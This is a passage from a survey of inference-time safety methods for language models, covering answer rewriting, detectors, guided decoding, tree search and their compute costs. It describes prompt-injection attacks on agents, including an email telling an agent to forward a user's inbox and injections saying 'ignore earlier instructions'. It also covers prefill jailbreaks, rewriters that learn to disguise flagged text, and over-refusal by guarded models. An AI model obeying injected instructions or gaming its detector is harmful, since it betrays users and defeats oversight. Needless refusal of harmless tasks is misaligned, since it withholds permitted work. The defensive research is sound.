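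Campbell and colleagues took their training data from BeaverTails, SafeRLHF and HarmfulQA, which include safe and unsafe answers to the same prompts. They used the unsafe answer as the original and the safe one as its correction. Unlike Aligner's corrections, most of these are separate answers rather than edits, so a corrector trained on them learns more to replace a bad answer than to repair it. In one HarmfulQA example, the original offers help with manipulating people, while the correction only asks what the user would like to know.

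The router's F1 score was above 80% on all three collections, and the version built on IBM's 2-billion-parameter Granite model did at least about as well as a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model without special training. But the labels treated as correct came from Granite Guardian, another IBM detector, so the score measures how well the two detectors agree. The test answers also came from the unsafe half of each pair, so they give little information about how often the router would send a harmless answer for correction.

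Two language models judged each rewrite against the original answer. The table gives the share of comparisons the rewrite won with the 2-billion-parameter Granite model, averaged over the six kinds of harm and both judges.

| Rewriter | BeaverTails | SafeRLHF | HarmfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Granite, prompt only | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| Trained correctors, tested individually | 93% | 96% | 97% |
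| Full system with router | 85% | 91% | 97% |

Training the correctors made almost no difference. The full system did worse on two of the three collections, probably because the router sometimes sent an answer to the wrong corrector or left a harmful answer unchanged. This suggests that better detection would improve the system more than better correction.

These win rates are all high partly because the rewrite only had to beat a harmful answer, which a plain refusal might also have done. Campbell and colleagues acknowledge that the correctors may neglect other qualities, such as relevance to the prompt. A prompt alone gave equally good corrections, so the main arguments for their system are its speed and modular design.

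### LLaDA-Guard: finding risky tokens and refilling them

LLaDA-Guard, also from September 2026, brings back the older method of masking and filling. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) built it on a masked diffusion model with 8 billion parameters. Most language models write from left to right, but a masked diffusion model learns to restore hidden tokens anywhere in a text, using the words on both sides.

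LLaDA-Guard is primarily a detector. It hides parts of a text and measures how well it can restore them under the label "safe" and under the label "unsafe". The score is

s = log P(text | unsafe) − log P(text | safe).

If both labels are equally likely beforehand, the probability that the text is unsafe is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). GeDi uses the same comparison to choose the next token, whereas LLaDA-Guard classifies text that already exists. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 score on six test collections was 84.9, practically the same as that of the best other detector, WildGuard (84.8).

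The program finds the risky tokens by masking each token in turn and recalculating the score. Suppose the toast scores 2, an 88% chance of being unsafe, and masking "senile" lowers the score to −1, or 27%. The difference of 3 measures how much that word contributes to the risk. The program masks the tokens with the largest differences, and LLaDA-Guard fills the gaps given the label "safe". A different detector, Qwen3Guard, then checks the new text. If it still classifies the text as unsafe, the program masks more tokens, up to a fixed limit.

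Lek and colleagues tested this on users' prompts, not on answers from a model. Qwen3Guard classified 37.6% of the unsafe prompts as safe after rewriting at the smallest budget, and 60.7% at the largest. They also tried finding the risky tokens through attention, which indicates which tokens a detector weights most when it classifies a prompt. That method reached at most 53.0%, so masking each token in turn located the risk more accurately.

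The conversion rate varied widely around the average, depending on the dataset. At the largest budget, the program converted 99% of the prompts from XSTest, 55% of those from ToxicChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, and 17% of those from OpenAI's moderation dataset. XSTest's prompts suit this method well because they are short and the danger often depends on a word or two.

A conversion can also succeed without keeping the user's meaning, because Qwen3Guard's approval counts as success. For example, the program changed a request for the best ways "to cause the end of the world" into one for the best ways "to understand the concept of the universe".

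In principle, the same procedure could edit an answer, since LLaDA-Guard can score an answer given its prompt. But the program has to calculate a new score for every token it tests, so a 600-token answer would need 600 scores before the first edit. Harmful instructions may also be spread over many sentences, so there may be no small group of tokens to replace. Lek and colleagues call the rewriting experiment a proof of concept.

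## What harm does rewriting miss, and what meaning does it lose?

An answer can be harmful because of its wording or because of its content. Suppose a chatbot tells a student, "Your essay is garbage, you moron, because the second paragraph contradicts the first." The harm is in the wording, so a polite paraphrase such as "Your essay doesn't work yet because the second paragraph contradicts the first" removes the insult and keeps the criticism.

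Suppose a model tells someone with type 1 diabetes, "Only morons take insulin every day, so just stop." A polite paraphrase would be "Many people don't need daily insulin, and you can simply stop." The insult is gone, but the advice could still kill the user, who may be more likely to follow it now that it sounds reasonable. Instructions for making a weapon are usually polite already, so paraphrasing them politely leaves them just as harmful. To remove this kind of harm, a rewriter has to correct the claim, leave out the instructions or refuse, all of which change the meaning.

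Most research on detoxification deals only with wording. Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora*, collected human rewrites in five languages. They counted only vulgar or profane language as toxic, and left out deep insults and hatred towards people or groups. Even so, the annotators could detoxify only 1,103 of 3,521 German comments, which were mostly about politics. Many of the others probably had no message apart from their hostility.

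Hostility can remain in the approved rewrites too. One Amharic message calls someone trash and says the writer doesn't want to see them. The rewrite changes "trash" to "not a good person" and keeps the rest. *AraDetox* (2026), a dataset of Arabic posts, reports that its rewrites largely keep the original claims, targets and stances. That is a success by the usual standard, but a rewrite that keeps the original claims would also keep a false claim about a minority.

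### Three measures that pull against each other

Researchers usually judge a rewrite by its remaining toxicity, how much of the meaning it keeps, and its fluency. A method can easily do well on some of these measures by doing badly on another. For example, copying the original keeps all the meaning but also all the toxicity. Replacing every answer with "Have a nice day" produces fluent, harmless text but loses the meaning.

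Real methods make the same trade-off in less extreme forms. The table shows how Bhan and colleagues' smallest-edit method compared with three older ones on the hate speech that Hallinan and colleagues had used to test MaRCo. Perplexity is relative to the original text, so a figure below 1 means the rewrite is more fluent.

| Method | Classified as non-toxic | Similarity in meaning | Wording kept | Relative perplexity |
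|---|---|---|---|---|
| CondBERT | 92.3% | 68.8% | 64.1% | 1.37 |
| ParaGeDi | 89.9% | 71.2% | 31.1% | 0.43 |
| MaRCo | 70.2% | 68.4% | 67.8% | 0.70 |
| Smallest edit | 82.9% | 86.4% | 86.1% | 1.24 |

CondBERT removed the most toxicity but made the text clumsier. ParaGeDi produced the most fluent text but kept less than a third of the wording. The smallest-edit method kept the most meaning but left 17% of the texts toxic.

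MaRCo's poor result is surprising, because it had the lowest toxicity in that earlier test. Hallinan and colleagues measured toxicity with Perspective API, while Bhan and colleagues used a different classifier and only tested texts that a classifier had first labelled toxic. A rewriter's ranking can evidently depend on which classifier scores its output.

Many evaluations multiply the three measures to get a joint score. A rewrite that scores 0.9 on two measures and 0.5 on the third gets a joint score of about 0.41 (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5), whichever measure is low. In a safety system, remaining toxicity is a much more serious problem than clumsy phrasing, so evaluating one requires the separate scores.

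### What multilingual evaluations found

Dementieva and colleagues compared methods in nine languages using a joint score for non-toxicity, meaning and fluency. A classifier estimated the probability that each rewrite was non-toxic. The meaning measure converted the original and the rewrite into lists of numbers and compared how similar the lists were. The fluency measure counted short runs of characters that the rewrite shared with a human-written rewrite. The table shows the average and the results for four of the languages.

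| Method | Average | English | Chinese | Arabic | Ukrainian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 0.608 | 0.711 | 0.201 | 0.695 | 0.790 |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.117 | 0.339 | 0.503 |
| Deleting listed words | 0.302 | 0.447 | 0.175 | 0.456 | 0.328 |
| Copying the original | 0.126 | 0.061 | 0.069 | 0.294 | 0.032 |

The best automatic method, a GPT-4 prompt that included an example of a similar kind of toxicity, reached little more than half the human score. Deleting the words on a list scored close to the GPT-4 prompt on average and beat it in English, Chinese, Arabic and Amharic.

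The human rewrites scored only 0.201 in Chinese, although they presumably scored perfectly on fluency, which was measured against those same rewrites. The classifier or the similarity measure must therefore have given low scores to rewrites that native speakers had checked and approved, so the results do not show that deletion is nearly as good as GPT-4.

In *Evaluating Text Style Transfer*, Protasov, Babakov and colleagues (2025) checked how well each automatic score agreed with human ratings of about 16,600 rewrites, produced by 20 systems in a 2024 competition. The group includes several of the researchers behind the nine-language comparison. The character-matching measure had almost no correlation with human judgements of fluency in five of the nine languages, including English. It penalises good rewrites that use different words from the reference. Of the three joint scores they compared,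 the old one agreed least with the human ratings in every language.

Newer measures did better, but none was best at everything. Language models generally judged toxicity better than the classifier-based scores did. In six languages, a similarity score that also used the human rewrite measured preserved meaning better than language models not trained for the task. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on human ratings did well on both toxicity and meaning, but its fluency judgements were weak outside English and Chinese.

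The competition's top ranking also changed with the choice of measure. Rykov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2024), in *SmurfCat at PAN 2024 TextDetox*, report that their system came first in the automatic evaluation and second in the human one. The 2025 competition covered 15 languages, according to *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which increases the need for reliable measures in less-studied languages.

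### Rewriting compared with control during decoding

A rewriter for a chatbot's answers often has to deal with harmful content, which is sometimes harmful only in context. For example, "How do I run faster?" is an ordinary question with a photo of a park but a dangerous one with a photo of a cliff edge. *Safety-Aware Contrastive Decoding for Contextual Safety in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses questions like this to compare a rewriter with the paper's own guided decoding method, SafeCoDe.

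SafeCoDe compares the model's predictions for the real image with its predictions for a noisy copy, which brings out the words that depend on the image. GPT-4o also judges whether the situation is safe. SafeCoDe then raises or lowers the scores of typical refusal words for the first five tokens of the answer.

In the rewriting system, the base model answers normally. GPT-4o then receives the image, the question and the answer, and either keeps the answer or replaces it with a refusal or a safer alternative. The table gives the share of correct decisions. A decision is correct if the system answers in a safe situation, or refuses or warns in an unsafe one. The last column comes from a separate set of requests that look alarming but are harmless.

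| Base model | Method | Correct decisions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | None | 50.8% | 7.3% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | Rewriter | 66.1% | 7.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | SafeCoDe | 74.1% | 6.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | None | 53.4% | 23.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Rewriter | 60.8% | 18.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | SafeCoDe | 65.0% | 6.3% |

A model that always answers would score about 50% on correct decisions, so the rewriter clearly helped. SafeCoDe did better than the rewriter on both measures with both models. Both systems used GPT-4o, so its knowledge alone can't explain the difference. With Qwen3-VL instead of GPT-4o as its judge, SafeCoDe still got 63.0% of decisions right and refused only 7.7% of harmless requests.

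The researchers were testing their own method, though, and the rewriter's instructions may have limited its performance. GPT-4o had to keep any safe answer, including needless refusals. This probably explains why so many of Qwen's needless refusals remained. A prompt that also asked GPT-4o to replace them might have closed much of the gap.

Neither method solved the problem. With SafeCoDe, Qwen still made the wrong decision in nearly two thirds of the unsafe situations. Its overall score looks better because it handled over 93% of the safe ones correctly.

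### Detecting, rewriting and checking again

Since one rewrite may leave some of the harm in place, a system can repeat the process:

1. The detector checks the answer, and the program releases it if it passes.
2. If it fails, the rewriter receives the answer, ideally with the passages that caused the problem.
3. The detector checks the new version.
4. The program returns to step 2 if the new version fails, up to a fixed number of rewrites.
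5. If the last version also fails, the program sends a refusal.

Suppose each rewrite has a 60% chance of removing the harm, and the detector wrongly accepts 5% of harmful versions and wrongly rejects 5% of harmless ones. If 100 harmful answers fail the first check, allowing one rewrite each produces 57 repaired answers, 2 harmful ones and 41 refusals. If the chances stay the same on each attempt, allowing up to three rewrites produces 90 repaired answers, 3 harmful ones and 7 refusals. As with resampling, extra attempts give harmful text more chances to pass.

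If the program released the last version instead of refusing, about 10 of the 100 users would get a harmful answer. In practice, each attempt may also be less likely to succeed than the one before, since a rewriter that failed once may fail again for the same reason. A rewriter that knows which passages triggered the detector could learn to disguise them, which is a form of safety hacking.

### When the loop can give a guarantee

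The loop can guarantee its result if the detector never misses its target. Zhang, Yu and colleagues built such a system, called BloomScrub, for long word-for-word quotations from copyrighted text (*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, EMNLP 2025).

Its detector uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of a large set. A lookup may produce a false match, but it never misses an item in the set. The researchers stored every run of 25 characters from the protected articles, ignoring differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters. The program looks up every 25-character run in an answer and joins overlapping matches. A 50-character quotation contains 26 of these runs, all of which the filter recognises, so the program always finds the whole quotation.

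If the longest quotation reaches the limit, the program gives the rewriter a list of the copied passages and asks for a new version. After a fixed number of failures, it refuses. No quotation longer than the limit can reach the user, however badly the rewriter performs. Rewriting only reduces the number of refusals. The guarantee comes from the exact check and the final refusal, so resampling with the same check would provide it too.

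Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on news articles and had it continue the articles' openings, which encouraged copying. Without protection, about 20% of the continuations contained a quotation of more than 100 characters. The table shows what remained after rewriting. A language model scored relevance out of 5.

| Articles | Refusal allowed | Quotations over 50 characters | Quotations over 100 characters | Relevance |
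|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | No | 10.9% | 0.0% | 2.9 |
| New York Times | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.6 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | No | 5.6% | 0.1% | 3.3 |
| CNN and Daily Mail | Yes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1 |

Without the list of copied passages, more continuations still contained over 50 copied characters (16.8% of the New York Times continuations and 12.1% of the others).

BloomScrub also did better than methods that act during decoding, the reverse of the SafeCoDe result. MemFree, for example, blocks any token that would complete a copied sequence, so some sentences lost word endings but kept most of the copied text. MemFree's longest match with the original article was 73 characters for the New York Times and 164 for the other collection, compared with 54 and 50 for BloomScrub without refusals. The researchers were again testing their own method, but a rewriter can reorganise a whole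 passage, while a token filter can't change the words before the one it blocks.

Even an exact check can block harmless text. Many of the quotations left after rewriting contained long names, such as "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", which has 62 characters. With a strict 50-character limit, the system would refuse an answer that needed this name. The system can also miss a close paraphrase of an article, which contains no long quotation. Zhang and colleagues describe this kind of copying as an open problem.

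No comparable check exists for harm in general. Nobody can list every harmful statement, and the same sentence can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. A system could check for exact copies of known weapon recipes, but a reworded recipe would pass. A detector that never missed harm would probably have to reject almost everything. With an ordinary detector, the loop guarantees only that the detector accepted each released answer.

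### Changing an agent's action before it runs

An agent is a language model that uses tools, for instance to send emails or delete files. The harm comes from what the agent does, so describing the plan more politely does not reduce it. The system has to change the action before the tool runs.

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system called TRIAD for this purpose. It is mainly aimed at prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent processes. For example, a user might ask an agent to summarise their inbox when one email contains an order to forward everything to a stranger. Blocking the whole task would stop the attack, but the user wouldn't get a summary.

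Before each action, a 9-billion-parameter detector called Tri-Guard reads the task, the history, the proposed action and the list of tools. It writes a short analysis and makes one of three decisions. "Proceed" lets the tool run. "Refuse" ends a task that is harmful in itself. "Update" returns the analysis to the agent, which proposes a new action for Tri-Guard to check. In the inbox example, the agent would drop the forwarding and continue with the summary. If Tri-Guard hasn't approved an action after three attempts, the program stops without running it. In 93% of cases, one revision was enough for Tri-Guard to choose "proceed" or "refuse".

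The researchers tested TRIAD on four agents, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They combined 51 harmless tasks with 40 malicious instructions, and put the instructions either in the user's request or in a tool's output. The table gives averages over the four agents and both kinds of attack.

| Detector | Attack succeeded | User's task completed | Agent refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 28.5% | 5.3% |
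| Same model without special training | 5.5% | 26.4% | 56.9% |
| Tri-Guard | 10.4% | 68.6% | 20.4% |

With the untrained model, the agents completed only about a quarter of the tasks. Training Tri-Guard to request revisions raised that share to more than two thirds but nearly doubled the share of successful attacks. Which model is better depends on how much damage a successful attack could do.

TRIAD also made the agents more cautious when nobody was attacking them, raising the average refusal rate on a separate set of harmless tasks from 1.6% to 15.6%. The attacks were fairly simple. They told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions and use a particular tool, sometimes after falsely claiming that the task was complete. An attacker who knew about Tri-Guard might write something harder to recognise.

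All the tools in the test were simulated. With real ones, a wrongly approved action could do damage that a later rewrite could not undo. Sun and colleagues therefore counted an attack as successful if the agent used the attacker's tool at any point, even if it then refused to continue.

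## How much computation does each method need for the safety it gives?

Making an answer safer at inference time always takes extra computation, because the system has to write more text, check it more often, or both. This can add about 1% to the computation for an answer or multiply it many times over, but it doesn't always make the user wait longer.

### The cost of one 500-token answer

A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter to process one token, an approximation that Cunningham and colleagues also use. A base model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 16 billion operations per token, or 8 trillion (8 TFLOP) for a 500-token answer. We assume a short prompt, whose computation can be ignored, and a detector with 1 billion parameters, which needs an eighth as many operations per token as the base model.

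A model can read a finished answer much faster than it can write one, because it processes all 500 tokens at once when reading but has to write them one at a time. The table assumes 20 milliseconds to write a token, 10 milliseconds for the detector to score one new token, and 0.2 seconds for any model to read a finished answer. The rewriter is as large as the base model, and the streaming detector has a 40-token buffer.

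| Method | Tokens written | Detector calls | Computation, TFLOP | First word appears | Answer complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 500 | 0 | 8 | at once | 10 s |
| Best-of-16, in parallel | 8,000 | 16 | 144 | 10.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Token filter, 10 candidates per step | 500 | 5,000 | 18 | at once | 15 s |
| Streaming detector | 500 | 500 | 9 | 0.8 s | 10 s |
| Rewriting, answer passes first check | 500 | 1 | 9 | 10.2 s | 10.2 s |
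| Rewriting, one rewrite and second check | 1,000 | 2 | 26 | 20.6 s | 20.6 s |

Best-of-16 takes 18 times as much computation as an unprotected answer but finishes only 0.2 seconds later, because the program can write all 16 candidates in parallel. Chips do this efficiently, as the HaloGuard speed test showed. If the program wrote the candidates one after another, the user would wait 163 seconds. However, even in parallel, the extra candidates take up memory and capacity that could serve other users. The user also sees nothing for ten seconds, whereas they could read an unprotected answer as it was being written.

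Rejection sampling uses much less computation than best-of-16 on easy prompts. The retirement toast takes 1.07 tries on average, or 9.6 TFLOP. Without a cap, the jailbreak that gets harmful answers 99% of the time takes about 17 tries, or 153 TFLOP and nearly three minutes.

The token filter generates only 500 tokens because the ten candidates at each step come from the same set of probabilities. Its 5,000 detector calls are practical only if the detector stores its earlier calculations and processes just the new token each time. If it processed the whole unfinished answer at every call, it would process about 1.25 million tokens, and the total would be around 2,500 TFLOP.

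Rewriting adds much computation only for answers that fail the first check. If 64 in 1,000 fail, as with the toast, the average is 10.1 TFLOP per answer, but users whose answers are rewritten wait twice as long.

### Measured delays

Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, timed a range of detectors guarding Llama 3 8B. Most delayed answers to harmless prompts by about half a second at most. The same detector caused more delay when it checked the answer than when it checked the prompt. Checking the prompt sometimes saved time, because the system could refuse before the base model wrote anything.

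Slower detectors were not much safer. GuardReasoner writes out its reasoning before it classifies a text, which made it one of the slowest detectors in the test. Checking prompts with it reduced the average attack success rate from 23.7% to 13.5%. WildGuard reduced the rate to 14.3% with much less delay, although it wrongly flagged somewhat more harmless prompts.

The best measurements for token filters come from Einbinder and colleagues. Their filter draws further candidates only if the first fails, which avoids most of the 5,000 calls in the table. If the first candidate failed at 2% of steps, a filter with up to ten candidates would make at most 590 calls for a 500-token answer. But their value network uses the base model's hidden states, so the large model has to run on every candidate the network scores, and each rejected candidate wastes one run.

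Generation slowed as their filter intervened more. On HH-RLHF prompts with up to ten candidates, it ran at 70.0 tokens a second when the permitted rate of needless interventions was 5%, 62.9 at 45%, and 48.8 at 85%. Allowing 80 candidates reduced these speeds to 66.7, 56.5 and 40.0 without a measurable gain in safety. At the 85% setting, the filter had to use a rejected token in about 70% of answers, whether the limit was 10 or 80 candidates. If the first ten draws all fail, another 70 seldom help, probably because the base model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens.

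### Tree search against best-of-N

Best-of-N completes every candidate, even one that goes wrong in the first line. Tree search compares unfinished answers and continues only the promising ones. It works well for math problems, so *Saffron-1* tested whether it also works against jailbreaks.

The paper compares best-of-N with two kinds of tree search. Beam search keeps a fixed number of unfinished answers, tries several continuations of each (its "children"), and keeps the best-scoring results. Monte Carlo tree search can write a few steps ahead to judge a branch before choosing it.

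In the attack, Llama 3 8B had to continue from the first 10 tokens of a harmful answer, such as "Step 1: Prepare the content:", and then wrote at most 32 tokens. Llama Guard 3 1B scored the candidates. Each method had about as much computation as best-of-32. The last row shows the paper's own method.

| Defence | Attack success rate, Harmful HEx-PHI | Attack success rate, Ai2 Refusals |
|---|---|---|
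| None | 89.7% | 66.0% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 79.4% | 43.5% |
| Beam search | 75.8% | 41.5% |
| Best-of-N | 58.2% | 28.5% |
| Saffron-1 | 40.9% | 17.5% |

The two standard tree searches did worse than the simplest method because they used so much of their computation budget on the detector. Best-of-32 calls the detector 32 times, once for each finished answer. A beam of eight unfinished answers with four continuations each needs 32 calls for every token, or 1,024 for a 32-token answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) states more generally that the computation needed to score finished answers grows with the number of answers, while the computation needed to score each step grows with the number of steps times the number of candidates per step.

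Raising the number of children in beam search from two to four cut the attack success rate from 78.1% to 56.2%, but increased the computation from 122 to 320 TFLOP. Best-of-N reached about 50% with only 90 TFLOP. Doubling the number of children would at most double beam search's computation if nothing else changed, so some other part of the search must have grown too.

In Monte Carlo tree search, looking two steps ahead reduced the success rate from 90.6% to 87.5% and raised the computation from 81 to 87 TFLOP. These tests used a tenth of the Harmful HEx-PHI requests, apparently only 32, since all four success rates are multiples of 1/32. The improvement may therefore come from a single request.

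The paper gives another reason why tree search does better in mathematics. Several attempts at a problem can be compared by their final answers, and the most common answer is often right. An open-ended reply to a harmful request has no final answer to compare, so the search depends entirely on the detector.

### One call for every possible next token

Saffron-1 reduces the number of calls with a new kind of detector called a multifurcation reward model. It reads the text so far and predicts the score that would result from adding each token in the vocabulary. When the toast has reached "too", a single call rates "senile", "busy", "old" and every other possible next token. The beam of eight therefore needs eight calls per token, however many candidate next tokens the program considers.

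To train it, the researchers ran Llama Guard on every opening of conversations from HH-RLHF, which gave them 4 million scores. They then trained a copy of Llama Guard to minimise

(M(s)ₐ − R(sa))²,

where s is an opening, a is the token that actually came next, R is the original Llama Guard's score, and M(s)ₐ is the new detector's prediction for that token. Each example trains only one entry in the list of predictions, so Llama Guard doesn't have to score the alternatives. The original scores ranged from −10 to 10, and most predictions were within 1 point of them.

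Training doesn't correct the predicted scores of tokens that never occur in the training conversations, so such a token could get a high score by accident and steer the search towards a harmful word. The program therefore bans these tokens. The paper gives non-English tokens as an example, so the ban could make the method unsuitable for some languages unless the developers add training data in those languages.

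At each step, the program uses only the most probable tokens that together hold 80% of the base model's probability. From all the resulting continuations, it keeps those with the highest predicted safety scores, and the search width is the number it keeps.

The method also avoids repeating calculations. Models normally store their internal results for earlier tokens in a cache. Saffron-1 arranges the caches as a tree, so that answers with the same opening share one copy. If four 32-token answers share their first 20 tokens, separate caches hold 4 × 32 = 128 entries, while the shared cache holds 20 + 4 × 12 = 68. Best-of-N used the same kind of cache in the scaling comparison, so the cache doesn't explain Saffron-1's lead.

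The next table shows how the attack success rate on Harmful HEx-PHI fell as the search became wider.

| Search width | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 89.7% |
| 1 | 82.7% |
| 4 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 49.7% |
| 32 | 38.2% |
| 64 | 33.6% |

On the smaller set of requests, Saffron-1 needed about 60 TFLOP to reduce the attack success rate to around 40%, while the best competing method needed about 190 TFLOP.

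### How far the Saffron-1 results go

Saffron-1 searched more efficiently than the other methods in the test, but a third of the attacks still succeeded at the largest width. The base model was a small one from 2024, and its answers ended after 32 tokens, so the test didn't count any harm that would have appeared later. If the method worked the same way on the 500-token answer above, a width of 64 would take about 576 TFLOP, or 72 times as much computation as an unprotected answer.

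The researchers looked at the quality of individual answers to harmful requests and found some more varied and helpful than the stock refusals of a model trained against this attack. They didn't measure how the search affects answers to harmless prompts, where always preferring the safest-looking token could make them needlessly cautious.

The detector also works only with base models that divide text into the same tokens, so a different model family may need a new detector. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can skip the search, as they can any other inference-time method.

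Blocking appears to need far less computation against this kind of attack. According to Anthropic, the first Constitutional Classifiers stopped about 95% of the jailbreaks that would otherwise have worked, while increasing computation by less than a quarter. The models and attacks differed from those used to test Saffron-1, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The classifiers only have to recognise and stop a harmful exchange, while Saffron-1 has to find a safe way to continue "Step 1".

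### Dropping poor candidates early

Best-of-N can save computation by abandoning weak answers before they are complete. Speculative Rejection, a 2024 method described in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, periodically scores all the unfinished answers and drops the lowest-scoring fraction.

Suppose a program starts 16 answers and keeps the better half after 100, 200 and 300 tokens. It writes 16 answers for the first 100 tokens, then 8 for the next 100, 4 for the next 100, and 2 for the last 200. This takes 3,200 tokens, compared with 8,000 for writing all 16 answers in full. Total computation falls from 144 to about 58 TFLOP, provided the detector stores its earlier calculations.

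Speculative Rejection relies on early scores predicting final scores. A harmful answer that opens with a reassuring disclaimer may survive all three rounds, while a harmless answer with an alarming first sentence may be rejected. Early rejection can then leave fewer safe answers to choose from than ordinary best-of-16 would.

### Stopping when an answer is good enough

A program can also adjust the number of answers it draws as it goes. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) applies optimal stopping theory, in which another draw is worthwhile only if the expected improvement outweighs the extra computation.

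For example, suppose the reward scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each draw carries a penalty of 0.005 on the same scale. If the best score so far is b, another draw improves it by (1 − b)²/2 on average. This equals the penalty when b = 0.9, so the program should stop at the first answer that scores at least 0.9. It needs 10 draws on average and ends with an average reward score of 0.95. Best-of-N with a fixed N would need 19 draws to reach the same average.

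Drawing answers one at a time saves computation but takes longer, because the program has to see each score before deciding whether to continue. With 500-token answers, ten draws in a row take about 102 seconds, while 19 in parallel take 10.2 seconds. Drawing in batches of five falls in between, averaging 12.2 draws and 25 seconds. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) balances computation against delay by weighting each separately, and tests the resulting rule in simulations with stored reward scores.

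The earlier paper measured how much computation adaptive stopping saves at the same quality, as scored by reward models. It used 200 prompts, four base models and two reward models, with 960 answers for each combination. These savings are weak evidence of safety, because if a reward model gives a high score to a harmful answer, the program will stop as soon as it generates one.

### Spending more on the opening

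A program can also keep the total number of candidates fixed and draw more of them where they matter most. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this is usually the opening, since the first sentences often determine whether the rest of an answer is harmful. Its method, AdaSearch, keeps the best of several candidates for each block of text, as blockwise controlled decoding does, but draws more candidates for the early blocks. With four blocks and 12 candidates in total, AdaSearch might draw 6, 3, 2 and 1 instead of 3 for each block.

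They compared AdaSearch with best-of-30 on eight base models. GPT-4.1 judged how often each method's answers were better than the base model's ordinary ones.

| Prompts | Best-of-30 | AdaSearch |
|---|---|---|
| HarmfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B | 75.4% | 89.4% |
| HarmfulQA, average of eight models | 79.1% | 87.5% |
| HH-RLHF, average of eight models | 70.5% | 76.9% |

A schedule that drew the same number of candidates for every block did better than best-of-30 but worse than AdaSearch, and one that drew more candidates for later blocks did worse than the even schedule. So part of AdaSearch's improvement over best-of-30 comes from choosing block by block, and part from drawing more candidates for the early blocks.

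These are win rates, so they don't measure how many harmful answers remained. The equal budgets cover only the text that the base model generates. Choosing by blocks also needs more calls to the reward model, although these took little compute because it had only 0.3 billion parameters. AdaSearch would probably help less against the attack in *Saffron-1*, where the attacker writes the opening of the answer.

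### Spending more on risky prompts

Most prompts are harmless, so a system can save a lot of computation by checking everything with a small detector and using a larger one only on suspicious prompts. In the first two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues built, the small detector checked all traffic and passed about 10% to a detector that needed roughly three times as much computation. On average, the system therefore used about 1/3 + 1/10, or 43%, of the computation needed to run the larger detector on everything.

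The two-stage design and other improvements together cut the computation needed for detection by a factor of 5.4 compared with the previous system. A more efficient large detector accounted for a factor of 3, so the two-stage design was responsible for only part of the reduction.

The small detector accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation, so replacing it with a linear probe saved a lot. A probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs an estimated 377,000 operations per token, about 21,000 times fewer than the estimated 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter detector. In a test on recorded jailbreaks, combining the probe with a larger detector that ran only on suspicious exchanges was safer than running the larger detector on every exchange, and used about a hundredth of the computation.

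Their system uses a probe to block suspicious answers, but the same probe could select which prompts get extra samples. If 5.5% of prompts received best-of-16 and the rest a single answer, the average compute per prompt would be 15.5 TFLOP, compared with 144 TFLOP for best-of-16 on every prompt.

However, extra draws help least on the riskiest prompts, since for the jailbreak in the earlier example they mostly turned refusals into harmful answers. Any extra computation on such prompts is better used for a more accurate check. Extra draws are more useful for prompts like the joke about a politician, where a cap of four tries nearly eliminates refusals and uses about 13 TFLOP on average.

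## How reliable are the detectors that all these methods depend on?

Developers usually measure a detector's accuracy on a fixed collection of labelled texts. For example, the classifier in Welbl and colleagues' test-time filter correctly classified 96.8% of the online comments held out for testing. But this accuracy holds only for similar texts. Selecting answers by their detector scores changes the mix of texts, and the detector is much less reliable on the answers that remain.

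### How selection changes the errors

In the retirement toast example, the detector flagged 64 of 1,000 toasts, and 45 of them (70%) were demeaning. That left 936 toasts, 5 of them demeaning. Suppose a second detector with the same error rates, but with independent mistakes, grades the 936. It flags about 23, of which only 4 or 5 (19%) are demeaning. The percentage drops because the 936 include far fewer demeaning toasts than the original 1,000, but nearly as many decent ones to flag by mistake.

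If the first detector also evaluates the outputs it selected, it flags none of them, although 5 are demeaning toasts. Ranking by reward may even favour these toasts, a problem called safety hacking. After selection, an independent detector can therefore overstate how harmful the output is, while the detector used for selection understates it.

The texts also differ from the ones the detector was trained on. Welbl and colleagues point out that Perspective API was built for comments in online discussions, not for text from language models. Cutting a continuation off after 20 tokens can leave a fragment such as "ass" from a longer word, which may wrongly raise the score.

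### What human raters found

To check the automatic scores, Welbl and colleagues asked people to rate 300 continuations from each version of their model, with at least three raters per continuation. On average, the human ratings fell along with the Perspective scores, so the methods did reduce toxicity. However, raters found far fewer toxic texts among the continuations that Perspective scored above 0.75 than would be expected from those scores. The gap widened with stronger methods or combinations of methods. After strong detoxification, most of the texts that still scored as toxic were false alarms, including a description of a Belgian-style ale, which scored 0.90, and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons, which scored 0.95.

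The rank correlation between Perspective's scores and the human ratings, which would be 1 if both put the texts in the same order, was 0.49 for the original model. It fell to 0.35 with the test-time filter and to 0.17 with both the filter and the cleanest training data, but adding PPLM to that last combination brought it back to 0.49.

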